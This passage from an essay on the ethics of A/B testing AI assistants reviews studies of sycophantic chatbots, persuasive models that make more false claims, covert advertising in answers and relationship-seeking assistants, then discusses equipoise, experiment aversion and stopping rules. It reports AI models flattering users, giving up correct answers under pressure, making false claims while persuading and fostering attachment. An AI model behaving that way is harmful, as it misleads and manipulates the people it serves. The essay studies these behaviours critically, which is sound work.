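Other results are mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with validating chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The study also included a chatbot with no special instructions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*), and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models of that kind had no effect on attitudes.

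Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned about 400 people to use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy or to get help writing emails. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were. But with only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

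### Which sycophantic variants could still be in equipoise

Naveed and Fain's figures on accuracy help to settle what a company could test. They asked each version questions about common misconceptions, then had a simulated user keep insisting on a wrong answer:

| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the others |
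| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Told to agree even against the facts | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, and making it much more so severely reduced its accuracy without making people like it more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found their more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. An expert could probably say little in favour of such a variant, so a company that tested one on its customers could not claim equipoise.

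The remaining argument, raised earlier, is that encouragement helps people persevere. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt better after talking to the sycophantic version, but over three weeks they showed none of the lasting benefits that support from other people tends to bring. Their conversations were about doubtful personal decisions, though, and an expert could reasonably think that praise works better for someone learning to program. That is a reason to test warmer encouragement of effort, but not to endorse mistakes.

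There is also contrary evidence that people like flattery. In OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users preferred the more flattering version. In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three styles chose the sycophantic one. Flattery trained into a model may be smoother than flattery prompted by an added instruction. Both results concern users' satisfaction rather than their welfare.

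Testing a variant that is less sycophantic than the current model is much easier to justify than testing one that is more sycophantic. The less sycophantic variant should be more accurate, but people may find it disrespectful and stop asking for advice, or turn to a competitor that flatters them. Specialists could honestly disagree about whether the gain in accuracy is worth that risk.

The researchers recruited from the general population, so these experiments can't show that either direction is safe for people who are manic or delusional.

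### More persuasive models made more false claims

The largest persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The main comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

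Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average model version moved opinion by 9.4 points. After a month, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Giving the model information about the individual user added less than half a point on average. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, and each claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Unfortunately, many of the extra claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The study includes several changes of the kind a company might make to its model:

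| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o to the March 2025 release | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training open models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 points, which may be chance | +4.9 points |

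The two releases of GPT-4o resemble the arms of an ordinary A/B test. When instructed to persuade, the later release was more persuasive but less accurate than the earlier one, though OpenAI presumably did not intend this. A company could therefore test such a variant without knowing it, unless it measured both persuasiveness and accuracy offline.

A model doesn't have to be less accurate to be more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They think the errors are more likely to be a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

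AI's persuasive advantage depends on what it is compared with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including four world champions of competitive debating, and the AI was more persuasive. Tappin, a lead author of the Hackenburg study, points out that the advantage shrinks when the alternative is a written message, and that the evidence is mixed when it is a video advert. Political adverts can also be inaccurate, and far more people will watch a 30-second advert than argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

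These comparisons matter to an election regulator, but they do little to excuse a company that tests a more persuasive assistant on people who came for help with something else. The Hackenburg study covered positions on both sides of politics, so pushing people harder towards whichever one the model was arguing for does them no good on average. If the variant also makes more false claims, experts have no reason to prefer it for users, so there is no equipoise.

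Equipoise is more plausible where specialists agree on the desired outcome. Suppose one variant uses accurate evidence to argue that a hesitant parent should vaccinate a child, while another presents the same evidence and leaves the decision to the parent. Doctors might well disagree about which variant is better, since the first could save lives and the second could preserve trust.

### Advertisements inside the answers

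A company has more to gain from persuading people to buy things. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one worked undisclosed adverts into its answers, and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might, for example, get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. Participants did not know the study was about advertising.

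The adverts made the chatbot 3 to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Half of those who received labelled adverts said they had not noticed any advertising language. The study is small, with about 60 people per chatbot if the groups were equal, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results suggest that monitoring satisfaction scores can't protect people from covert advertising, which may even raise those scores.

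Experts could not honestly disagree about whether users are better off without undisclosed adverts in answers. The adverts make the answers slightly worse, and people can't allow for a bias they don't know about. Advertising pays for a free service that users value, which is a fair argument for adverts, but clearly labelled ones beside the answer could pay for it too. It is less clear whether labels inside an answer work, and a company could reasonably test different designs, as long as it measured how many people noticed the labels.

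### Warmer assistants and attachment

The most relevant experiments on wellbeing varied an assistant's style over about a month. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

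Differences between the styles were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended up about 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text. Even this difference is doubtful, because the analysis adjusted for daily time with the chatbot, which the voices also changed. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the balance that randomisation creates.

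People who used the chatbot longest were also lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign how long anyone talked, so lonely people may just have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the small changes over the four weeks came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the season.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had more control over the behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking". Its behaviour ranged from formal and distant to joking, claiming feelings and acting like a friend. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

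The results changed over time:

- In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale of 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points.
- Attachment was stronger with the relationship-seeking versions. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher, and so was the wish for AI companionship in future.
- Emotional health was no different (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05), and neither was social health (0.04, with a margin of 0.06).

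A one-week A/B test would therefore have measured the friendly versions' appeal near its peak and ended before anyone could see that the appeal was fading while users' attachment remained.

Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person developed this pattern, which would be about 217 people in an arm of 5,000. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and a company would normally compare versions that differ less in style. But attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, a little above that of the typical model released in 2025, so making a model even slightly friendlier could increase attachment.

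Experts could still honestly disagree about these variants. Some would see attachment without health gains as a warning sign, since the time might otherwise go to friends or sleep. Others would see a harmless pleasure, like following a soap opera, and could note that people were no worse off after a month. A friendly manner, unlike a false answer, isn't a defect in itself. A trial comparing a slightly warmer assistant with a slightly cooler one can therefore be in equipoise for most adults, but it would have to run for months and measure attachment and social life to resolve the disagreement.

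### Two weeks without AI

None of this shows whether people would be better off without an assistant. De Freitas and colleagues, whose work Tappin summarises, had people spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. The chatbot's benefit therefore depends on what it is compared with, and the experiment did not measure which of these activities a chatbot replaces in real life.

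Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied what people did when they lost access to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked access to AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the control group.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which is a small effect. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had gone without AI for two weeks would be the less lonely about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent no less time working. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16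 standard deviations among the 71% who answered the follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing at either point.

This result warrants caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept away the people who depend on it most. Those who complied with the two-week ban earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the control group. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the group asked to give up AI. The researchers had also planned for a sample that could detect an effect three times as large as the one they found. When a study of that size finds a small effect, the estimate is often exaggerated, so a replication could easily find a smaller one.

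The study answers part of Tappin's objection because it compares AI with what people actually do without it, which for these users sometimes meant talking to another person. De Freitas and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely than an evening alone would, but over a fortnight can still replace small exchanges with people that would have helped more.

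Experts could disagree about whether an ordinary user should have an assistant at all, since a slight increase in loneliness may be acceptable in return for help with work. The finding also suggests a more practical test, which would compare a variant that answers as usual with one that occasionally recommends asking a colleague or relative. Nobody knows whether the second would bring people together or merely irritate them. If it did bring them together, they might use the assistant less, and a company that judged the test by engagement would probably reject that variant.

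### Which models the researchers tested

Most people in these experiments talked to models that companies have since replaced. Ibrahim and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o. The newest models in the Hackenburg study were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues needed access to their model's internal workings, so they used an open model far smaller than the leading ones. Two studies used more recent models: Conlon and Schwardmann used GPT-5.2 for about half of their conversations, and Naveed and Fain used GPT-5.4-mini. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up whichever assistants they were using between May and July 2026. None of the trials of different styles used the flagship models released in late 2026.

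Some of the findings probably still apply to newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result did not depend on which of their two models people talked to. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy. But when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness differed more between two releases of GPT-4o than they would expect from using 100 times as much computing power. A company therefore can't assume that a published result for last year's model applies to its new variant, but it can use the result to decide what to measure.

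### A standard of care for assistants

In medicine, researchers usually compare a new drug with the standard of care, the treatment patients would normally receive. Competent doctors also consider that treatment adequate, so it is both a fair comparator and a minimum standard. An AI company's current model is likewise what users would otherwise get, but people outside the company may not have judged it adequate.

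Comparing an assistant with having no AI would not work either. Poor medical advice from an assistant might still be better than none, but that would hardly justify testing the assistant on people who could have had a better version. A friend or a professional is a more natural standard for some requests, but it would be unreasonable to require every assistant to match a therapist before it could help with an email.

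A workable standard would probably depend on what the person is asking for. It could start from what people would otherwise do and add the minimum that specialists would expect:

| What the person wants | What they might do instead | What every arm should do at least |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Search the web | Be about as accurate as a search, and keep a correct answer when the person objects |
| Advice about a quarrel | Ask a friend or brood alone | Consider the other person's side |
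| Help choosing a product | Read reviews | Label any recommendation that a seller has paid for |
| Company | See friends or watch videos | Not discourage the person from seeing other people |
| Help with depression | See a therapist or join a waiting list | Follow advice that clinicians accept, and encourage treatment |

Experiments give some support to several of these minimums. Tappin describes two studies in which people who used a chatbot became about as well informed as people who searched the internet, so it is realistic to require that a variant inform users as well as a search would. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies about quarrels were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise. A company can check whether a variant's replies leave out that perspective before any user sees the variant.

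The minimum would apply to both arms of a test, including the current model. The company could freely compare variants that met it wherever experts disagreed or the differences were trivial. Specialists would argue about the details, but doctors still run trials despite arguing about what counts as standard treatment.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people into seriously harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines explain what "otherwise" means. It could refer to what people would have decided without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information. A company that compares a manipulative variant with a slightly less manipulative one might find little difference in what people decide, even if both lead them into choices they would not have made without AI.

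Access to alternatives complicates the standard most in mental health. In a four-week trial that Tappin discusses, a specialised chatbot called Therabot improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Critics replied that being on a waiting list may itself make people worse, so the chatbot could have seemed less effective if compared with a therapist or another treatment. Some people do wait months for a therapist, and a waiting list is a fair comparison for them, but not for a test of two versions of a chatbot that the company can already provide.

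## The argument that testing is safer than releasing untested

A company can launch a new version of its assistant for everyone without showing that it is better than the old one. If the company instead gives the new version to half of its users and compares the results, critics may ask about equipoise and consent. Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and lawyer, thinks the untested launch deserves more scrutiny than the test. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she argued that nobody requires, or feasibly could require, evidence of safety and effectiveness before most new products and policies come into use, and that a responsible company should therefore test its own products continually.

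### Meyer's argument

In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer describes a chief executive who suspects that some employees are saving too little for retirement. She could send everyone the usual letter about the company's savings plan, or a new letter that adds how much colleagues their age are saving. Few people would object to either. But if she sends everyone the new letter and savings rise, she can't tell whether the letter was why. She could find out by sending each letter to a randomly chosen half of the staff.

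The general argument runs:

1. A company may give everyone A without first proving that A is better than B.
2. It may also give everyone B without proof.
3. In an A/B test, each person gets either A or B and nothing else.
4. The test therefore exposes nobody to anything the company could not have given them anyway.
5. The test also produces knowledge about what A and B do, which a launch does not.
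6. Someone who would accept either launch therefore has no good reason to object to the test.

Meyer calls the tendency to object to the test but not to the untested launch the "A/B illusion". Users' lack of consent to the test doesn't justify treating the two differently, because they did not consent to the launch either. They couldn't have given informed consent to it, since nobody knew its effects.

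Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a product affects its users, so that the people who bear the risk may also benefit from the results. She allows a company to skip consent only if asking for it would spoil the results, not just because asking is inconvenient. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers, and Meyer excludes those tests too. She probably could not defend a test of whether flattery brings people back more often, because the company would profit from the answer even if its users did not benefit.

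### Whether people dislike experiments or only what is in them

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to test whether the illusion is common. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections. In one version he printed safety precautions on doctors' badges, in another he hung a poster listing them, and in a third he randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster. Participants rated how appropriate his decision was from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

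The researchers found smaller gaps in six of seven other settings, including self-driving cars and teachers' wellbeing. Staff at a hospital network reacted much as the public did, and scientific literacy made almost no difference. In the four studies where they sorted people's explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, although nobody in the policy stories had consented either.

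Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that people who objected to an experiment might have disliked only one of its arms. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert is objectionable to 60% of them, even if nobody minds randomness, while each dessert alone is objectionable to only 30%. Some of the 2019 results fit this pattern. In the retirement plan study, 19% objected to each policy and 37% objected to the experiment, which is close to the sum of 38%.

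A fair comparison would set the experiment against each person's less favoured policy. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so the critics estimated the missing ratings by pairing different people's answers. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 and the less favoured policy 3.44. The critics thought the other two scenarios were flawed. For instance, only the director who ran the experiment appeared to know of two ways to save lives and to withhold one from each patient.

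The same three researchers reported six studies of their own in *Critical condition* (2020). When people accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception and unequal outcomes.

Meyer's team did not accept that their analysis had a problem, and they settled part of the dispute by asking the same people about all three options. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, surveyed 1,955 people about five scenarios:

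| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less favoured policy | Average rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
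| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. The critics were therefore wrong that dislike of one policy explains every objection. But people don't dislike all experiments. Most participants thought the experiment was the best choice for the walk-in clinic, where patients already received whichever drug their doctor happened to favour.

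According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found experiment aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. The other six varied the wording, the countries and the questions. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that those studies changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. Some of those studies' measures did show aversion.

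In a larger study of medical and public health trials, *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024), Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and only 6 to 35% rated it above both. But neither group was averse on average to a trial comparing two Covid vaccines. Vogt and colleagues suggest that this was because people could see that nobody yet knew the answer. The explanation doesn't fit every result, because clinicians still disliked a trial of steroids for Covid. If it is broadly right, though, people object less when they can see that there is equipoise.

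### What public aversion can show about ethics

Meyer thinks people are mistaken when they object to an experiment but accept an untested launch, because there is no relevant difference between the two. At least one of those judgments must then be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. People could become consistent by accepting the experiment, as Meyer hopes, or by objecting to the untested launch as well. For an assistant that gives personal advice to hundreds of millions of people, objecting to both seems at least as reasonable.

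Some objections may also point to real differences. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarises six problems that Stéphane Baele found in experiments on development policy, including treating equal people unequally, using people as means to knowledge, and leaving researchers' responsibility unclear when a trial does damage. The inequality objection has some force against an AI company, since two subscribers might pay the same price and get advice of different quality, but it is weaker for a short test of two equally good versions.

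The surveys suggest that users may resent a test when they learn of it. Meyer and colleagues worry that decision-makers who expect resentment will either stop testing or test in secret, and they think both responses are bad. But the surveys don't show whether a company's own tests are acceptable. Participants mostly judged well-meaning hospital directors and doctors, and none of the scenarios involved an assistant that flatters people. Public approval also doesn't make a test right, as the participants who accepted deception in *Critical condition* illustrate.

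### Where equipoise returns

Companies sometimes use Meyer's reasoning as if it replaced equipoise, but the argument depends on it. In slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer lists what must be true before the conclusion follows:

- Either A or B would be acceptable if everyone received it.
- Neither is objectively better, and people don't prefer one to the other.
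- It is morally acceptable to treat people unequally for a while.

She uses "equipoise" to mean the requirement that neither option be better. Meyer and colleagues also accept that many ethicists would reject a trial that gave some people a treatment known to be worse than the standard of care.

The word "may" in the argument's opening premises could also mean either legally or morally permitted. In most places a company may legally give everyone a more flattering assistant, but that doesn't make it morally acceptable. Premises about the law alone can't support a conclusion about ethics. If the premises are about ethics, the company has to show that it would be morally acceptable to give each arm to everyone, not just that nobody would stop it.

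Whether a launch is acceptable also depends on what the company knows. A team with no reason to suspect a variant is harmful might reasonably launch it, but launching it would be reckless if the team's own evaluations had shown that it endorsed twice as many delusions. Meyer's argument is strongest when the company truly doesn't know which arm is better, and it weakens as evidence against one arm builds up.

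### Two tones of voice that nobody can rank

Suppose a company can't decide whether its assistant should sound brisk or relaxed. Both versions give the same advice and admit the same errors, and neither claims to be the user's friend. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone alone didn't make people feel more in the right about a quarrel, so specialists would have little reason to prefer either version.

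Meyer's argument succeeds here. The company could give either tone to everyone, so it wrongs nobody by dividing them at random for a few weeks. If it chose by instinct, it might easily choose badly. Meyer told Nautilus in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that people reach positions of power for many reasons, but not because they can magically foresee what will work.

A test by the education company Pearson shows how instinct can mislead. Pearson gave students at different schools one of three versions of its software, two of which displayed encouraging messages. People condemned the test when they learned of it, although hardly anyone would have minded if Pearson had shown the messages to everybody. Meyer's slides put the number of problems attempted at 212 without encouragement, and at 156 and 174 with the two messages. (Trying more problems isn't the same as learning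 more, so even this result leaves open which version was best for the students.)

### A variant that staff suspect is sycophantic

Suppose experienced staff have tried a variant and think it flatters people. Meyer's comparison still gives some reason to test it. If the variant would push one user in 1,000 into a seriously bad decision, a test arm of 5,000 people would produce about five such decisions, while a launch to 500 million would produce about 500,000. Given only those two options, the company should run the test.

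But it has other options. It can measure sycophancy offline, and the result should determine what happens next:

- If the variant is no more sycophantic than the current model, the staff's worry was probably mistaken and a live test is reasonable.
- If it is clearly more sycophantic and has no benefit that specialists take seriously, the company should fix it or drop it.
- If it endorses slightly more errors but also encourages people to persevere, specialists may disagree. A live test could then be in equipoise, provided that it measured errors and perseverance.

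Meyer allows that a variant can be dropped without a test. Her example is Facebook adjusting its news feed to swing an election. An experiment could show how well this worked, but Facebook should not be doing it at all, so it should stop without running one.

A test can also fail to provide the knowledge that is supposed to justify it. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o could not show whether the expert testers were right to be uneasy, but its good results gave managers a reason to overrule them. Such a test may be worse than none, because a company without favourable results might have listened to its testers.

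### An arm made worse on purpose

Companies sometimes want to know how much damage a fault does. An engineer might delay some users' pages by a tenth of a second to measure the value of speed. Similarly, a company could train a deliberately sycophantic variant, give it to a random group of users and count the bad decisions that followed. The company would never release this variant to all users, and managers might spend more on reducing sycophancy after seeing the results.

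Meyer's argument can't justify this test. It would be wrong for the company to give everyone the worse version, so the test exposes people to something they would not otherwise have faced. Clinical equipoise also forbids the test, because one version is meant to be worse.

The dating site OkCupid did something similar when it told some pairs of users that they were good matches although its algorithm had predicted the opposite. It wanted to know whether the algorithm worked or whether people got on because it had told them they would. Meyer thinks the outrage was misguided. The question was reasonable, because if the algorithm was useless, OkCupid was misleading all of its users. But Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people objected to being lied to, and OkCupid could not have defended giving everyone false scores. If the experiment was justified, it must have been because the answer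 was valuable and the harm was small, not because of the A/B illusion.

Medical trials may give some patients a worse treatment under strict conditions. Researchers may use a placebo when no proven treatment exists, or when patients risk no more than temporary discomfort or a delay in relief. Adding a tenth of a second of delay probably meets a similar standard. Testing a sycophantic assistant might meet it with informed volunteers and low-stakes questions, which is roughly how academic researchers have studied flattery, but not with customers who are deciding whether to stop their medication.

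Often the company can learn much the same thing by making one arm *better*. For example, it could instruct its model to put accuracy before agreement, as Naveed and Fain did, and give that version to half of a test group while the rest keep the current model. Any difference in their decisions would show how much the current level of sycophancy worsens people's decisions, and nobody would get a less accurate assistant than before. The test would not show the effects of much higher levels of sycophancy, but a company that doesn't intend to make its model that sycophantic has little need to know them.

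### Whether the company would ship it to everyone

People who run online experiments often use a simple rule: if you wouldn't ship a variant to all of your users, you shouldn't give it to some of them. *Ethics in Controlled Experiments* (2020), a chapter in a handbook on A/B testing, tells engineers, product managers and executives to learn when they need expert advice on ethics. The rule suits these readers because they can apply it to every experiment without convening a panel.

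Asking whether the company would be willing to release a variant to everyone works well in the two extreme cases, since either tone of voice passes and the deliberately sycophantic arm fails. The test is less useful for the suspect variant because a company may be willing to release something harmful. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update to everyone. A company that judges its product by engagement will pass any variant that it expects to raise engagement.

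The question is also too strict if taken literally, because a careful team may not yet know whether a variant is good enough for everyone. That uncertainty is often why it wants a test. A better question would be whether the company would ship the variant if the results matched the team's expectations. This question would catch the GPT-4o case only if someone other than the team answered it, such as specialists who had seen the offline results and were thinking about users' welfare. It would then be close to clinical equipoise, though it leaves out whether the current model is better.

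### Weighing information against harm

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a more flexible method. They describe an evaluation team as choosing, from all the evaluations it could run, the one with the highest value of:

expected information gain − expected ethical harm − expected cost

The harm is a weighted sum of separate harms, such as loss of privacy and unfairness, and the team has to choose the weights. The formula helps because it compares a live test with other ways of learning the same thing, while Meyer's argument mainly compares it with a launch. Here are some invented scores for the variant that staff suspect is sycophantic:

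| Evaluation | Information | Harm | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline prompts | 40 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Four weeks with informed volunteers, measuring their decisions | 70 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| One week with unsuspecting users, measuring return visits | 10 | 15 | 5 | −10 |

The team should begin with the offline prompts. Running them again after that would teach it little, so the trial with volunteers would probably be the best next step.

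The result depends heavily on whose benefit from the information counts. The live test scores only 10 because return visits reveal little about users' welfare. If the company also counted what the answer was worth to its business, it might put the information at 60. The live test would then total 40 and rank first, even though the harm to users would be the same. Gupta and colleagues don't settle whose benefit should count, so a company could use the formula to justify almost any profitable test.

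They acknowledge other difficulties. A single figure for harm can hide that a few people suffer most of it. People also disagree about what counts as harm, as they did over Facebook's emotion experiment. And developers can easily talk themselves into accepting a definite harm now for a vague benefit later.

Forecasts of how a model will behave can be wrong. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay through user studies and stress tests before releasing it on Twitter in 2016, then withdrew it within 24 hours because users had found a way to make it produce offensive posts. Tay's failure is a reason not to rely only on offline tests. It also suggests starting a live test with very few people.

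Gupta and colleagues add that information has value only if the team acts on it. They measure that value as the benefit of the best action after the evaluation, compared with taking no action. If managers would release a variant whatever the results, the test has no value by this measure and can't justify even a small harm. Meyer also thinks a responsible company must respond to what it finds. If it tests people without consent, learns something important and changes nothing, she thinks it may at least have to tell its users.

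Unlike equipoise, the formula allows a company to give people an arm it knows is worse if the information is valuable enough. Gupta and colleagues mention an alternative that would prevent the worst cases by rejecting any evaluation whose expected harm exceeds a fixed limit. For assistants, the limit should apply to the most vulnerable users rather than to the average user. Nuclear regulators similarly consider the whole range of possible accidents and add safety margins where they are uncertain. A company could then use the formula to choose among tests within the limit.

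### If strict rules drove companies to stop testing

Suppose a company needed a panel's approval to test a variant on 5,000 people but no approval to launch it to 500 million. It could avoid the panel by skipping the test, and users would be worse off. Meyer describes a similar problem among employers. Economists help firms run experiments on savings letters, but ethics boards sometimes insist that the firm tell employees afterwards. Some managers refuse because they fear an outcry, so they choose a letter by instinct and send it to everyone.

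The danger is probably smaller for AI companies, which need A/B tests for commercial reasons. Most promising ideas for online products fail, so a company that stopped testing would release many useless changes. But a company might replace randomised tests with gradual launches that have no comparison group. Anthropic's trouble diagnosing the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how much harder it would then be to notice harm.

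This is a good argument against regulating only the tests, but a rule could cover untested releases too. Meyer calls this a "third option", alongside testing a product after launch and never testing it. She thinks trials before launch are probably a good idea for some kinds of product that aren't currently required to have them, those with a high enough chance of serious harm. The need for such trials in medicine became clear after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects before anyone had tested it properly. Meyer adds that digital products are unusually quick and cheap to test, so their makers have a stronger duty to find out what a change does before releasing it to everyone.

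The simplest way to avoid rewarding untested launches would be to require the same offline evidence and expert opinion for a change whether a company planned to test it or launch it. This would apply to changes meant to make an assistant more agreeable, more persuasive or more like a friend, but not to changes such as altering a menu. A launch might also require a live test, so that experimenting would never be more heavily regulated than launching.

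Companies would still need to run experiments after launch under such a rule. Somebody has to be the first to use a new version, and a short trial with a few thousand people can miss effects that are rare or slow. If worrying but inconclusive evidence appears later, the company may be the only one able to run an experiment large enough to resolve the question. Meyer argues that a company that ignores such evidence neglects its responsibility and exploits its users.

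## When a test has to stop

A trial can begin in equipoise and lose it as results arrive. If more patients die on the new treatment than on the old one in the first six months, researchers have to decide whether they may still give the new treatment to people who enrol later. They examine such results in an interim analysis, which takes place while the trial is still running. Before the trial starts, they set a stopping rule, which defines the interim results that will end it.

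Stopping a trial too late leaves people on a treatment that experts already know is worse, while stopping too early may change how doctors treat everyone afterwards because of a chance result. A company that tests a warmer assistant faces both risks. It can also check its results every few minutes, which makes it more likely to mistake chance for a real difference.

### Why frequent looks mislead

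Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. That figure assumes that they look once. Each extra look gives chance another opportunity, as the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* shows for two equally good treatments and evenly spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
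|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Each look includes all the earlier data, so five looks produce fewer than five times as many false alarms as one. Even so, a product manager who checks a two-week test every day and stops at the first significant result will see a false alarm between 19% and 25% of the time. Kohavi and Longbotham warn engineers that this "peeking" requires a correction.

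Stopping early also exaggerates the effect. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes simulated trials in which the true difference between the arms was 0.35 standard deviations and researchers checked the results up to ten times. In the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53, about 50% too high. Trials tend to stop early when luck has pushed the estimate up. A company that stops as soon as a variant looks good will therefore overestimate its benefits, and may accept harms that the real benefits would not justify.

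### The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of a false alarm across all the looks is 5%. Statisticians measure the evidence with a z-score, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. With one look, a z-score of 1.96 is enough.

Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same threshold at every look, higher than a test with a single look would use. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary starts extremely high and falls with each look. For five looks, it requires a z-score of 4.562 ÷ √i at look i.

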